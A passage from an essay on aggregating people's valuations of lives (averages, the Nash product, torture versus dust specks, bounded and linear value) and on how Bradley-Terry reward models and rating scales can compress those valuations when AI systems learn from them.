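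The same type of model also failed in another way when respondents chose between saving people of different ages. It assigned a value of 1 to a child under five, 0.79 to a person aged 5 to 18, 0.11 to one aged 19 to 40 and −0.71 to one over 40. Many respondents had preferred to save the younger group no matter how many older people they could have saved instead. A model in which value is proportional to the number of people saved can fit those choices by giving older people a negative weight. A system that used this weight directly would treat saving a 50-year-old as a harm. Redfern and colleagues reject that interpretation because no respondent they interviewed argued for it.

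The method also changed how much people valued a child's life relative to an adult's. What people would pay to reduce risks implied that a young child's life was worth 1.1 times that of an adult under 40, while their choices between programmes implied 9.1 times. Redfern and colleagues think the programme choices reflected a real preference that the payments did not. That is plausible, because people gave clear reasons for favouring children, but the exact ratio depends on the same fragile model.

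GiveWell did not adopt the results directly. It objected that valuing a life at over $10 million was "an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence" and would imply that poor countries' governments should act very differently. A funder might reasonably set the answers aside for that reason, but what governments spend is weak evidence of what their citizens value. The survey still had some influence. In 2019, GiveWell doubled the value it placed on saving a young child, from 50 to 100 times the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

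In 2020, GiveWell revised its weights for different ages, giving 60% of the weight to a survey of about 70 of its largest donors and 10% to one staff member's earlier judgements. The other 30% went to years of life lost, partly as a stand-in for the Ghana and Kenya results, which GiveWell found too jagged to use. Redfern and colleagues had proposed a different way to combine sources, with default weights that GiveWell could change. They based the defaults on the share of people who passed the comprehension tests, which was 63% for payments and 89% for programme choices. But people who understand a question may still refuse the trade it asks about, so passing a test doesn't make their answers easy to use.

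How to count refusers is still an open question. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* explains why the organisation recommended another $299,083 for IDinsight to review the evidence and test new methods. GiveWell says that taking the refusals at face value would greatly inflate the weight it puts on preventing deaths. If 38% of people value a life at $10 million and everyone else values it at nothing, the average is still $3.8 million, about 40 times the published estimate.

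### Averages, medians and infinity

Averaging is difficult whenever answers span many orders of magnitude. Suppose three raters are asked how many mild cases are as bad as one severe case, and they answer 1, 10 and 10^12. The table shows three ways to combine their answers. The geometric mean multiplies the three answers and takes the cube root, which amounts to averaging their logarithms.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
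|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^11 | 10 | 21,500 |
| 1, 10, 10^15 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 10 | 215,000 |
| 1, 10, "no number", counted as infinite | infinite | 10 | infinite |
| 1, 10, "no number", counted as a million | 333,337 | 10 | 215 |
| 1, 10, with the refusal left out | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

The most extreme rater almost entirely determines the mean. The mean also depends on which way the question is asked. If the raters instead state what fraction of a severe case equals one mild case, their answers become 1, 0.1 and 10^-12. The mean is then about 0.37, which makes one severe case equal to 2.7 mild ones, rather than the 330 billion implied by the same opinions when the question is asked the other way. The median and the geometric mean give the same exchange rate either way.

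The median works like a majority vote. At any exchange rate above 10, two of the three raters think the mild cases should take priority, and at any rate below 10, two think the severe case should. The median doesn't depend on how strongly anyone disagrees, so the third rater has the same influence with an answer of 11 as with 10^12. This protects the result from careless answers but discards a sincere view that one outcome is vastly worse than another.

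The geometric mean compares answers by ratio, so an answer ten times too high cancels out one ten times too low. This is sensible if raters share an underlying exchange rate and their errors are multiplicative. It makes less sense if they hold different moral views, because nothing about those views implies that the fair compromise lies halfway between the logarithms of their answers.

A group's medians can also fail the chain test when every member passes it. Suppose one rater matches one A with 1 B and one B with 1 C, a second answers 10 and 100, and a third answers 100 and 10. If each is consistent, they match one A with 1, 1,000 and 1,000 Cs. The medians of 10 Bs per A and 10 Cs per B imply 100 Cs per A, but the median for that comparison is 1,000. The geometric means are 10, 10 and 100, which pass the test.

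If a refusal ("no number") is treated as infinity, a single one makes both means infinite, while the median stays finite until half the group refuses. The median would therefore be finite for Kenya and infinite for Ghana. Replacing infinity with a large number avoids this, but the researcher's choice of number then largely determines the result. The geometric mean in the table is 215 with a ceiling of a million and 21,500 with a ceiling of 10^12. Leaving refusers out gives 3.2, but this ignores the people with the strongest views.

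Averaging may be the wrong way to treat some refusals. Someone who compares individuals first rejects any exchange rate between cysts and lives, rather than reporting a very large one. A system could record such refusals separately by learning the share of people who refuse each trade and the exchange rates of those who accept it. It would still need a rule for acting when the groups disagree, but it could distinguish disagreement about whether to trade at all from disagreement about the rate.

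### Putting raters on the same scale

When raters give scores instead of exchange rates, those who use bigger numbers have more influence on the total. A common remedy is to rescale each rater's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. This assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. Another is to divide each rater's scores by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores vary equally. This assumes that the options' value varies by the same amount overall for everyone. Neither method can give extra weight to a rater for whom more is at stake.

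Both methods also depend on which options the questionnaire includes. Suppose a system must choose between saving a million lives and preserving a forest. A linear rater scores the lives at 1,000,000, the forest at 500,000 and doing nothing at 0. A logarithmic rater scores them at 6, 7 and 0. When each rater's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the lives get 1 from the linear rater and 0.86 from the logarithmic rater, while the forest gets 0.5 and 1. Saving the lives has the higher total, 1.86 to 1.5.

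Now suppose the questionnaire also asks about saving ten billion lives, although nobody can do that. The linear rater gives this 10,000,000,000 and the logarithmic rater gives it 10. On the rescaled scores, the linear rater's strong preference for a million lives over the forest shrinks to 0.00005 points, while the logarithmic rater still prefers the forest by 0.1, so the forest wins. Dividing by the standard deviation also reverses the choice.

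A single question about an astronomical outcome can leave linear raters with almost no influence over any ordinary choice. Logarithmic raters keep most of their influence because their scores barely rise between a million and ten billion. A system that pools raters this way would favour compressed values even if it had learned each person's values perfectly.

### A sum or a product

A system could multiply the scores instead of adding them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares the two approaches. The utilitarian sum weights each group's benefit by the group's size and adds the results. The Nash product raises each group's benefit to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For three equal groups with benefits u1, u2 and u3, the sum favours the option with the largest u1 + u2 + u3, and the product favours the one with the largest u1 × u2 × u3.

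Multiplying raters' scores together keeps their choice of units from affecting the ranking. If one rater multiplies all their scores by a thousand, the product for every option rises by the same factor. In the forest example, the lives score 1,000,000 × 6 and the forest scores 500,000 × 7, so the lives rank higher whether or not the questionnaire mentions ten billion. But the product needs a meaningful zero, and it gives poor results near that zero. An option that leaves one group with nothing scores zero however much everyone else gains. Moore and colleagues avoided this by using only benefits of 1 or more.

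Participants saw three health proposals and were asked which was the "best compromise". In one example, each proposal cut the cost of a medical visit for three groups of 33 people. One proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), while the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Other questions were about travel time, waiting time or years of life.

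When the sum and product rules disagreed, participants clearly favoured the product. Without charts, they chose the product's proposal in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the sum's in 37 (17%). With charts, the product's share rose to between 67% and 76%, even when the chart showed each proposal's total as an area, which should have helped the sum. Participants also preferred the product to a version of the sum that penalised inequality and to a rule based only on the worst-off group.

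The result is weaker evidence for multiplication than it looks. Participants were asked for the best compromise, which invites people to look for a proposal every group could accept. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal did the most good. People can also spot an even split, such as $51 each, without multiplying. Participants without charts had trouble with the task itself. When the best proposal was the same under both rules, they chose it in only 42% of answers. Moore and colleagues don't claim that people multiply in their heads, and they surveyed only American adults.

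They also tested language models, giving them written descriptions of the rules' steps instead of charts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of scenarios where both rules agreed, it beat chance only when the prompt described the product. It did better in a second set with randomly chosen benefits. Smaller models were closer to chance. GPT-4 therefore shared people's preference for the product over the sum, but these results don't show that it combined values in the same way.

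In practice, the two rules often agree. Moore and colleagues applied them to 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values for and against actions in everyday dilemmas, and the rules disagreed in 1,521 of them, or about 1.5%. The rate depends heavily on the numbers used. It reached 17% in their own scenarios when they drew benefits at random from 1 to 101.

The rules can disagree much more when the numbers are very large, because ranking options by their product is the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. Suppose there are two equally large populations. One plan saves ten billion people in the first and 100 in the second, while another saves two million and one million. The first plan saves over 3,000 times as many people, but the second has twice the product, so a system that used the product would choose the second even if every rater valued lives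 linearly. Moore and colleagues' participants never saw a benefit above 101, so their answers are weak evidence about whether people would accept that choice.

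## Torture and dust specks: whether compressed values are mistakes

Combining raters' answers doesn't show whether those answers were right. A rater might give up saving a million lives for certain only for at least a 60% chance of saving ten billion. Whether that answer needs correcting depends on what the right probability is, and philosophers disagree about that. Much of their argument concerns a more extreme case. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, asked which is worse: fifty years of torture for one person, or a dust speck in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. Each speck irritates the eye for a fraction of a second and has no other effects, such as causing a car crash.

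In the notation 3^^^3, each extra arrow repeats the previous operation. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is a tower of three threes, 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes. A tower of only four threes already has about 3.6 trillion digits.

With 3^^^3 specks, compression alone doesn't lead anyone to choose the specks. Suppose the torture is a trillion times as bad as one speck. Under linear value, slightly more than a trillion specks outweigh it. Under n^0.2, it takes about 10^60 specks, and under log10(n + 1), a number with about 300 billion digits. These numbers are all negligible next to 3^^^3, so all three raters should choose the torture. To choose the specks, a rater needs a ceiling on how bad specks can be in total, or a reason not to add them up at all.

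### The argument by small steps

The best-known argument for choosing the torture proceeds by small steps instead of comparing torture directly with a speck. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), begins with one person in water at 200 degrees. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees seems worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees seems worse again. If each step lowers the temperature by a hundredth of a degree and multiplies the number of people by a hundred, the water reaches 110 degrees, roughly a hot bath, after 9,000 steps. By then there are 10^18,000 people in the water, and if every step made things worse, their mild discomfort is worse than the original torture.

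The argument has two premises. Replacement is the claim that making a pain very slightly weaker while giving it to vastly more people makes things worse. Transitivity is the claim that if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. Anyone who chooses the specks has to deny one of these premises.

| View | Does every small step make things worse? | Do the steps chain together? | Choice |
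|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value | Yes | Yes | Torture |
| Bounded value | No | Yes | Specks, if their ceiling is low enough |
| Torture in a higher class than lesser pains | No | Yes | Specks |
| Limited aggregation (trivial harms don't count against grave ones) | Yes | No | Specks |

Denying Replacement has odd results. Suppose a rater's concern for n people in pain grows as n/(n + 1,000,000), and each hundredth of a degree makes the pain 0.1% milder. This rater agrees with the first five steps, which bring the number of people in the water to ten billion. The rater's concern is then almost at its maximum, so at the sixth step the rater would rather have a trillion people at 199.94 degrees than ten billion at 199.95.

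Denying Transitivity also creates a problem. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each swap and end up with what they started with, three pennies poorer. They could avoid this by refusing some of the trades, but Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to believe that whether to swap A for C should depend on how they got A.

Bentham's Bulldog trusts the two principles over the intuition about specks because a principle covers many cases. If our intuitions about cases are right 90% of the time, even a true principle will seem wrong in about ten cases in a hundred, so one apparent counterexample is weak evidence against it. That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb. But most of the 9,000 steps involve more people than anyone can picture, so the argument relies on Replacement holding for populations so large that our intuitions may be no better than they are about specks.

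### Intuitions about very large numbers

Broome (2004) says in *Weighing Lives* that "we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers", including philosophers'. He compares ethics to building bridges. Early builders could judge a log by eye, but spanning wide rivers with steel and concrete required engineering. Broome thinks we should likewise rely on theory when tens of billions of people are involved.

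*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) uses similar doubts to defend the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Huemer argues that several distorting factors may explain why this seems false.

The comparison with bridges has a weakness because engineers can test a bridge by loading it, but nobody can test a moral theory that way. Philosophers instead check theories against judgements about cases, usually small ones. Small cases can't determine the shape of the value function, so Broome's argument gives us a reason to ignore the rater's 60% but no figure to replace it.

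Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, tries to defend the intuition without assuming that we can imagine large numbers. He compares two years of excruciating torture with mild hangnail pains that last a minute each. The torture seems worse than 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years' worth of hangnails. Pummer argues that if some huge number of hangnails would seem worse than the torture to a person who could truly picture it, our confidence that the torture is worse should start to fall as the number rises. He says that for many people it doesn't.

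But 128 years may be too short to show a change. Pummer considers someone who thinks 10,000 hangnails are worse than one second of torture. At that rate, two years of torture would equal about 630 billion hangnails, or 1.2 million years of them. Someone with this linear view would also say the torture was worse at every duration on Pummer's list, because 128 years is only about a ten-thousandth of the way to their tipping point. Pummer replies that many people abandon the 10,000-to-one rate once the torture lasts minutes or hours. Those judgments are better evidence for his view than the list of years, because they involve durations and numbers that people can picture.

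In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) reviews evidence from willingness-to-pay surveys and from people's diminishing sensitivity to deaths, and also finds the case for dismissing these intuitions unconvincing.

### Harms too small to count

Defenders of limited aggregation think the number of specks doesn't matter. In Voorhoeve's version, each person who stands to be harmed has a claim to help, which is stronger the more help would benefit them and the worse off they are. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims. A claim to avoid a speck is far too weak to be relevant to a claim to avoid torture, so even 3^^^3 specks count for nothing against it. But pain at 199.99 degrees is relevant to pain at 200, so this view accepts every small step.

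In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff describe a case by the philosopher Tomlin in which such a rule behaves strangely. Suppose we can save either one dying person, with a claim of 100, or ten people from severe impairments, with claims of 10.05 each. A claim is relevant if it is at least 5% as strong as its strongest competitor. All the claims here are relevant, so the ten win by 100.5 to 100.

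Now suppose one person with a mild impairment (a claim of 1) joins the dying person's side, and a billion such people join the other side. The one mild claim competes with severe impairments, so it is relevant and raises the dying person's side to 101. The billion mild claims compete with a death, so they are irrelevant and add nothing. The ten people now lose, although their side gained a billion people and the other side gained one.

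Some defenders avoid this by matching claims in stages, so that a minor claim can still count once stronger claims have cancelled out. But then a minor benefit can break a tie between two lives. In the philosopher Frances Kamm's example, a doctor can save either of two dying people, and saving one would leave enough medicine to cure a third person's sore throat. In experiments with 383 participants, Kneer and Viehoff found that people's judgement that such benefits are irrelevant was as robust as their other judgements in favour of limited aggregation. Matching claims in stages therefore handles Tomlin's case better, but it is further from ordinary opinion.

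The experiments also tested Voorhoeve's explanation, which depends on when people could decently put themselves first. Participants' limits on favouring themselves did not correlate significantly with which harms they treated as irrelevant when choosing between strangers. People may therefore refuse to trade specks for torture for some other reason, or for no reason.

The separateness of persons is one reason people give for not adding up the specks, but it can't by itself explain why specks don't add up when broken legs do. A commenter on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* argues that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion isolated events, whereas one mind experiences all of the torture. That is true, but two broken legs in two people are also isolated events, and most of us think two are worse than one.

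Refusing to add up small harms also creates problems when outcomes are uncertain. Bentham's Bulldog borrows an argument from Huemer, in which we can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe or take a one-in-N chance of preventing one torture, where N is unimaginably large. Preventing the stubbed toes seems clearly better. But if the same choice arises in each of N distant galaxies, choosing the toes everywhere prevents billions of stubbed toes in each galaxy, while taking the chance everywhere prevents one torture on average. So either enough stubbed toes outweigh a torture, or the right choice on Earth depends on what happens in other galaxies.

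Yudkowsky (2008), in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, makes a related objection to putting torture in a higher class than lesser pains. Almost everything we do slightly changes the chance of something terrible, so if any effect on the higher class took priority, lesser pains would never influence a decision.

### Linear and bounded value

Yudkowsky argues that value should be linear in the number of lives saved, because saving one life should not matter less when other lives exist elsewhere. Saving three lives is therefore worth three times as much as saving one. On this view, people who value saving 50,000 lives about as much as saving 5,000 have failed to multiply.

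Mennen argued in 2017 that linear value fits people's preferences badly, and returned to the subject in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*. Suppose humanity can either grow to 10^100 people with long, happy lives, or take a 10% chance of growing to 10^102 and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble produces ten times as many happy lives on average, but Mennen expects almost everyone to refuse it. They probably would, but they might refuse because they dread extinction or dislike risk, rather than because they think the additional lives are worth less.

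Mennen's other argument is about extremely unlikely promises. If a stranger asks for five dollars and claims to have magical control over 3^^^3 lives, someone with linear values should pay unless the stranger is almost unimaginably unlikely to be honest. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) uses "fanaticism" for the view that, for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better. Mennen thinks that someone who would refuse to pay however large the promise has bounded values. A merely compressed value function, such as a logarithm, wouldn't justify always refusing, because a logarithm is unbounded and the logarithm of 3^^^3 is still unimaginably large.

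Bounded value also has a strange consequence. If total value approaches a ceiling, the value of another million lives depends on how many other lives there are, including those far away or long over. One of the arguments Russell examines is about this consequence.

This dependence also makes the 60% answer hard to defend. The rater who gave it took the logarithm of the number of people saved, as if nobody else existed. Suppose the rater instead takes the logarithm of everyone alive, including eight billion people who are safe either way. Saving a million people then adds about 0.00005 to the logarithm, and saving ten billion adds about 0.35. The required chance falls from 60% to about 0.015%, close to the linear answer of 0.01%. A bounded function that reaches half its ceiling at a million people gives about 0.02%. So the belief that extra people matter less in a well-populated world can't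 justify an answer near 60%, and the rater would have to care about how many people this particular act saves.

Another argument for non-linear value comes from a 2025 online essay, which argues that if one computer is already running a perfect simulation of a happy person, running the same simulation on a second computer adds no value. On this view, value depends on the range of different experiences in the world, and each additional person tends to add less to that range as the population grows. Far fewer than 3^^^3 distinct human minds are possible, so nearly all of 3^^^3 people would have to be exact duplicates, and most of the specks might add no further harm.

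A critic replied that a good experience is good whether or not someone else has already had it. Even if we accept the essay's view, it doesn't support strong compression at ten billion people. The essay's author thinks value may rise faster than population at first, because a conversation needs two people and some civilisations need billions. The author expects the range of experiences to fill up only at far larger populations.

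### When the background population is large

The calculation with eight billion bystanders is one case of a general pattern. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) compare additive theories, which give each life a value and add up the results, with non-additive theories such as average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare. They ask what happens when a large background population Z exists whichever option we choose.

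They show that average utilitarianism then agrees with an additive theory called critical-level utilitarianism. This theory subtracts a fixed level c from each person's welfare before adding, and here c is the average welfare of the background population. If V is the critical-level value of a population and |X| is the number of people in X, then whenever V(X) is greater than V(Y), average utilitarianism also prefers X as long as

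|Z| > (|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

In an example adapted from theirs, ten billion people have a welfare of 1. We can raise their welfare to 2, or leave it unchanged and create another 100 billion people with a welfare of 1.5. The table shows the average welfare for different numbers of background people with a welfare of 0.

| Background people | Average if we raise welfare to 2 | Average if we create 100 billion people |
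|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 1 billion | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 10 billion | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 trillion | 0.020 | 0.144 |

With no background population, average utilitarianism favours raising welfare, however many people we could create. According to the formula, it favours creating the new people, as total utilitarianism does, once the background population exceeds about 4.3 billion.

The result depends on how well off the background population is. If its average welfare were 1.6 and it were large enough, adding people at 1.5 would make the world worse under average utilitarianism. How large the background must be also depends on the options being compared. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several egalitarian theories and for theories in which extra people have diminishing value, but they can't give a formula for the required size that covers the broad class of diminishing-value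 theories. They argue that the real background, which may include past people, animals and distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population.

This makes compressed values harder to defend for outcomes that are small relative to the background population, but it may not do so for astronomical ones. With a trillion background people at a welfare of 0, creating either 10^20 or 10^30 people at 1.5 brings the average to almost exactly 1.5. Average utilitarianism ranks the larger population higher, but would justify hardly any risk to get it.

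The result also doesn't apply to limited aggregation, which depends on whose claims compete with whose. Average utilitarianism gives no reason to choose the specks, because the number of people is the same either way. If all 3^^^3 people get a speck, average welfare falls by the harm of one speck, whereas torturing one of them hardly changes it.

### Compression as a preference

Some people think there is no right answer to find. In their view, a value function only summarises what a person would choose. If someone would give $80 to save either 2,000 birds or 200,000, then making the gift is worth $80 to them, regardless of the number of birds. Telling them that saving 200,000 is worth a hundred times more would be trying to change their values, since they haven't got any fact wrong.

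But the same person might say that the deaths of 200,000 birds are far worse than the deaths of 2,000. A system would then have two answers, and calling both preferences doesn't settle which one it should act on.

Whether compressed values are mistakes could matter a great deal if groups with different values had to share resources. Suppose some people mainly want Earth to go well, and others want as many happy lives as possible across the universe. They could agree that the first group gets Earth and the second gets everything else. Both groups do very well under this agreement if the first group's compressed values are real preferences. But if those values come from a failure to grasp the numbers, the first group has given away almost everything it would have cared about on reflection.

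### Telling errors from values

A researcher could show raters where their answers conflict and see which answers they keep. Someone who chooses the specks could go through the 9,000 temperatures and say where they would stop. A person with bounded values should be able to name the step where they would stop, while one who accepts limited aggregation could agree to every step and deny that the steps can be chained together. Someone who had never noticed the conflict might change their mind. This approach is more specific than asking people to think harder, which only slightly changed answers about population size.

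But a person may keep an answer out of stubbornness or change it to please the researcher. Even a sincere change doesn't show which answer was the mistake, because the argument by small steps proves only that the rater can't keep all of their answers. One person might give up the specks and another Replacement.

Researchers can also test a rater's values by regrouping the same lives. Yudkowsky points out that people who pay as much to save 5,000 lives as 50,000 could spend $100 on five efforts that save 25,000 lives in total when one effort would have saved 50,000. For the ten-billion question, a researcher could ask about one programme that saves ten billion people and about 10,000 programmes that each save a different million. A rater who values each programme at the log10 of the lives it saves gives the single programme 10 and the 10,000 programmes a total of 60,000, although both options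 save the same people. Unless the rater cares how the work is divided, at least one of those valuations is wrong.

Like the adding-up test for surveys, this test can't show which value function is correct. A rater with bounded values who keeps track of how many people are already safe will value both plans equally, as a linear rater does. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because a rater might prefer 10,000 separate programmes on the grounds that they are unlikely to all fail together. The question therefore has to say that every programme is certain to work.

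Researchers can also keep the numbers fixed and change the wording. *Feeling Moral* offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, and reports that most people choose to save the 400. If exactly 500 people are in danger, the same choice is between 100 certain deaths and a 10% chance that all 500 die. Yudkowsky reports that most people take the gamble when the choice is described this way. Someone who switches between the two descriptions is responding to something other than the number of lives.

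A changed answer doesn't show which description better reflects the rater's values. The wording may also have changed the question, since the version about saving lives omits how many people are in danger. A steady answer doesn't prove that the rater understood the numbers either, since someone who misreads "billion" could make the same mistake under both descriptions.

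## How a rater's distortion enters a learned reward

Whether or not compressed answers are mistakes, a system would learn from them through a reward model, so what it learns also depends on how developers fit that model. A reward model can copy the raters' compression. It can also produce compressed scores even when every rater values lives linearly, because it learns how often people agree, which may be a poor measure of how much they care.

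### From choices to rewards

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of options, recording which one a rater preferred. They then fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. Rearranging this gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. If raters split evenly, the two rewards are equal. If 90% prefer A, its reward is 2.2 higher, and if 99% do, it is 4.6 higher. The split among raters is the only information in the data about the size of the gap.

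Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that the best fit reproduces the true choice probabilities if some set of rewards can produce them. Otherwise, it gives the closest probabilities the model allows. As with the Global Burden of Disease study's comparisons, adding a constant to every reward does not change the predictions.

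For the rewards to measure value, people's errors have to become rarer at exactly the assumed rate as the difference in value between options grows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU). Here U is the option's expected value to the person and β is how reliably they choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, and the fitted reward is β times the person's value, plus a constant.

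### Two ways to get the same logarithm

Suppose raters value saving n lives at log10 n and choose with β = 1.53. A billion lives are worth three units more to them than a million, so the reward gap is 3 × 1.53, or 4.6, and 99% choose the billion. A trillion lives are worth another three units, so 99% also choose a trillion over a billion. The reward model learns 1.53 × log10 n, which is the raters' value function in different units. It therefore reproduces their logarithmic compression, whether that compression is an error or a considered view.

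Now suppose the raters value every life equally, but one answer in a hundred is a slip, because someone misreads the question or clicks the wrong button. Again, 99% choose a billion lives over a million and 99% choose a trillion over a billion, so the learned rewards are the same as before. Going from a billion lives to a trillion raises the reward by 4.6, as much as going from a million to a billion, although it saves a thousand times as many additional people.

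If 99% also preferred saving a million people to saving nobody, a system that followed this logarithmic curve would require a 43% chance of success to take the ten-billion gamble, even though all its raters would have accepted a 0.01% chance.

The Bradley-Terry model could learn linear values only if raters' mistakes almost disappeared as the numbers grew. If raters agreed 99% of the time on the first step, the second would need a reward gap of about 4,600, which means odds of about 10^1996 to one against a mistake. No real group of raters is that careful, and no survey could be large enough to measure such a low error rate.

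Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice shows the same problem, since nearly everyone agrees about both. They also tested how much information about importance gets lost. A chatbot model trained on their labellers' stated prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is unsurprising because only the first model had seen prices, but the prices should have helped much less if the choices had already captured how much each improvement mattered.

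### The spacing of the questions

The reward in the second case is logarithmic because of the numbers the researcher chose to compare. Each step added 4.6 to the reward because 1% of raters mistakenly chose the smaller number, and each step happened to be a thousandfold increase. The table shows the total reward for going from a million lives to a billion if raters compare only neighbouring numbers and 99% choose the larger one in each comparison.

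| Steps between a million and a billion lives | Number of steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandfold step | 1 | 4.6 |
| Tenfold steps | 3 | 13.8 |
| Doublings | about 10 | about 46 |
| Steps of a million lives | 999 | about 4,590 |

In the last row, every extra million lives earns the same reward, so the fitted function is linear. This would match the raters' real values, but only because the researcher chose equal steps. A survey that used doublings up to a billion and then jumped to a trillion would make the first range look ten times as important as the second. The difference in reward that a model learns between two outcomes therefore depends partly on how many questions the designer put between them.

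Asking about more distant pairs reveals the problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose 99% of raters also choose a trillion lives over a million. The two steps of 4.6 add up to 9.2, which predicts 99.99%. No set of rewards fits all three results, so training finds a compromise. If raters compare each pair equally often, the slips compress the rewards further, from 4.6 to 3.9 per step, and the model predicts 98% agreement for neighbouring numbers and 99.96% for the distant pair.

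### When everyone agrees

If every rater chooses the larger number, the log-odds of that choice are infinite. Preference data often looks unanimous in this way because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers. An appendix to *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that fitting such data exactly would require an infinite reward gap.

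A reward model can often avoid this by learning from similar pairs. If raters disagree about whether polite answers are better than short ones, the model can learn a moderate gap from many such comparisons. That doesn't help when raters choose between saving more people and saving fewer, because nearly all of them agree in the similar cases too.

Something else then has to stop the gap from growing. Developers use regularisation, which means discouraging extreme fits, for example by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. Suppose raters make N unanimous comparisons between two outcomes, and training minimises

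N × ln(1 + exp(−d)) + d²/2,

where d is the reward gap. The first term falls as d grows and the second rises. With a thousand comparisons, the best gap is 5.2, and with a million it is 11.4. Neither figure depends on whether the larger programme saves twice as many people or a trillion times as many.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the choices directly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports an argument by Azar and colleagues that this removes an important source of regularisation, so the system may always give the same answer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) keeps a reward model and adds a penalty that guarantees a finite best fit. This keeps rewards from growing without limit, but it adds no information about how much better a billion lives are than a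 million.

When raters agree almost completely, a single mistake can also change the fitted reward gap substantially. If one of 100 raters picks the wrong option by mistake, the gap is 4.6. If two do, it is 3.9, and if none do, it is infinite. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a bound on the error in a fitted reward gap, and this bound grows very large as agreement approaches 100%. The paper recommends comparing options that are close in reward.

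Closer numbers wouldn't help for lives, because nearly everyone would rather save 1,001,000 people than a million. Raters would instead have to weigh trade-offs like the ten-billion gamble.

The fragility can spread to other choices. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies what happens when a model combines two lopsided preferences to predict a third. Suppose 99% of raters would rather save a billion people than a million, 98% would rather end malaria than save a million, and nobody has compared saving a billion people with ending malaria. The Bradley-Terry model subtracts the second reward gap from the first and predicts that 67% would save the billion rather than end malaria.

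But if the model had learned 98.01% instead of 99% for the first comparison, it would predict 50%. If it had learned 99.99%, it would predict 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for this last case, but their formula gives 0.995.) A few careless raters or randomness in training can easily shift a learned probability by one percentage point, and in this example such shifts determine whether the system is indifferent between the two outcomes or almost certain that one is preferred.

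### Ceilings from rating scales

Pairwise choices have no built-in maximum, so a reward learned from them can keep rising as long as raters compare larger and larger numbers. A model trained on 1-to-7 ratings learns to predict the average rating, which can't exceed 7, so its reward has the same maximum.

Such a scale is hard to use even for a rater who wants to be linear. If 1 means saving nobody and 7 means saving ten billion people, saving a million should get 1.0006, which rounds to 1, the same score as saving nobody. A rater who gives the million a higher score has to compress the rest of the scale. Whitfill and Slocum make a similar point about ordinary rating scales, where a 5 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as a 1.

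The training method can add to the problem. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes an earlier method that squeezes predicted total rewards into the range from 0 to 1, divides that range into one band per rating, and pulls each prediction towards the middle of the band for its rating. With seven equal bands, the method pulls a 6 towards 0.79 and a 7 towards 0.93. If a rater gave a million lives a 6, and gave both ten billion and a trillion a 7, the model would learn a gap of about 0.14 between a million and ten billion, and none between ten billion and a trillion.

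Kharyal and colleagues propose using only the order of the ratings. Their method takes one example from each rating class, ranks the examples by predicted reward, and penalises differences between the predicted order and the raters' order. It allows different rewards for outcomes with the same rating, and it can add a new class when an outcome falls outside the existing range. A rater who had already given ten billion lives a 7 could therefore give a trillion an 8.

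Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if people rate without error and the model is flexible enough, the raters' true reward function is always among the new method's best fits, whereas the earlier method can rule it out. But every other function that puts the classes in the same order fits equally well, including linear and logarithmic ones, so the new method removes the artificial ceiling without showing what should replace it. They tested the method on simulated robots, where a developer mainly needs to know which movements are better.

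### Errors that raters share

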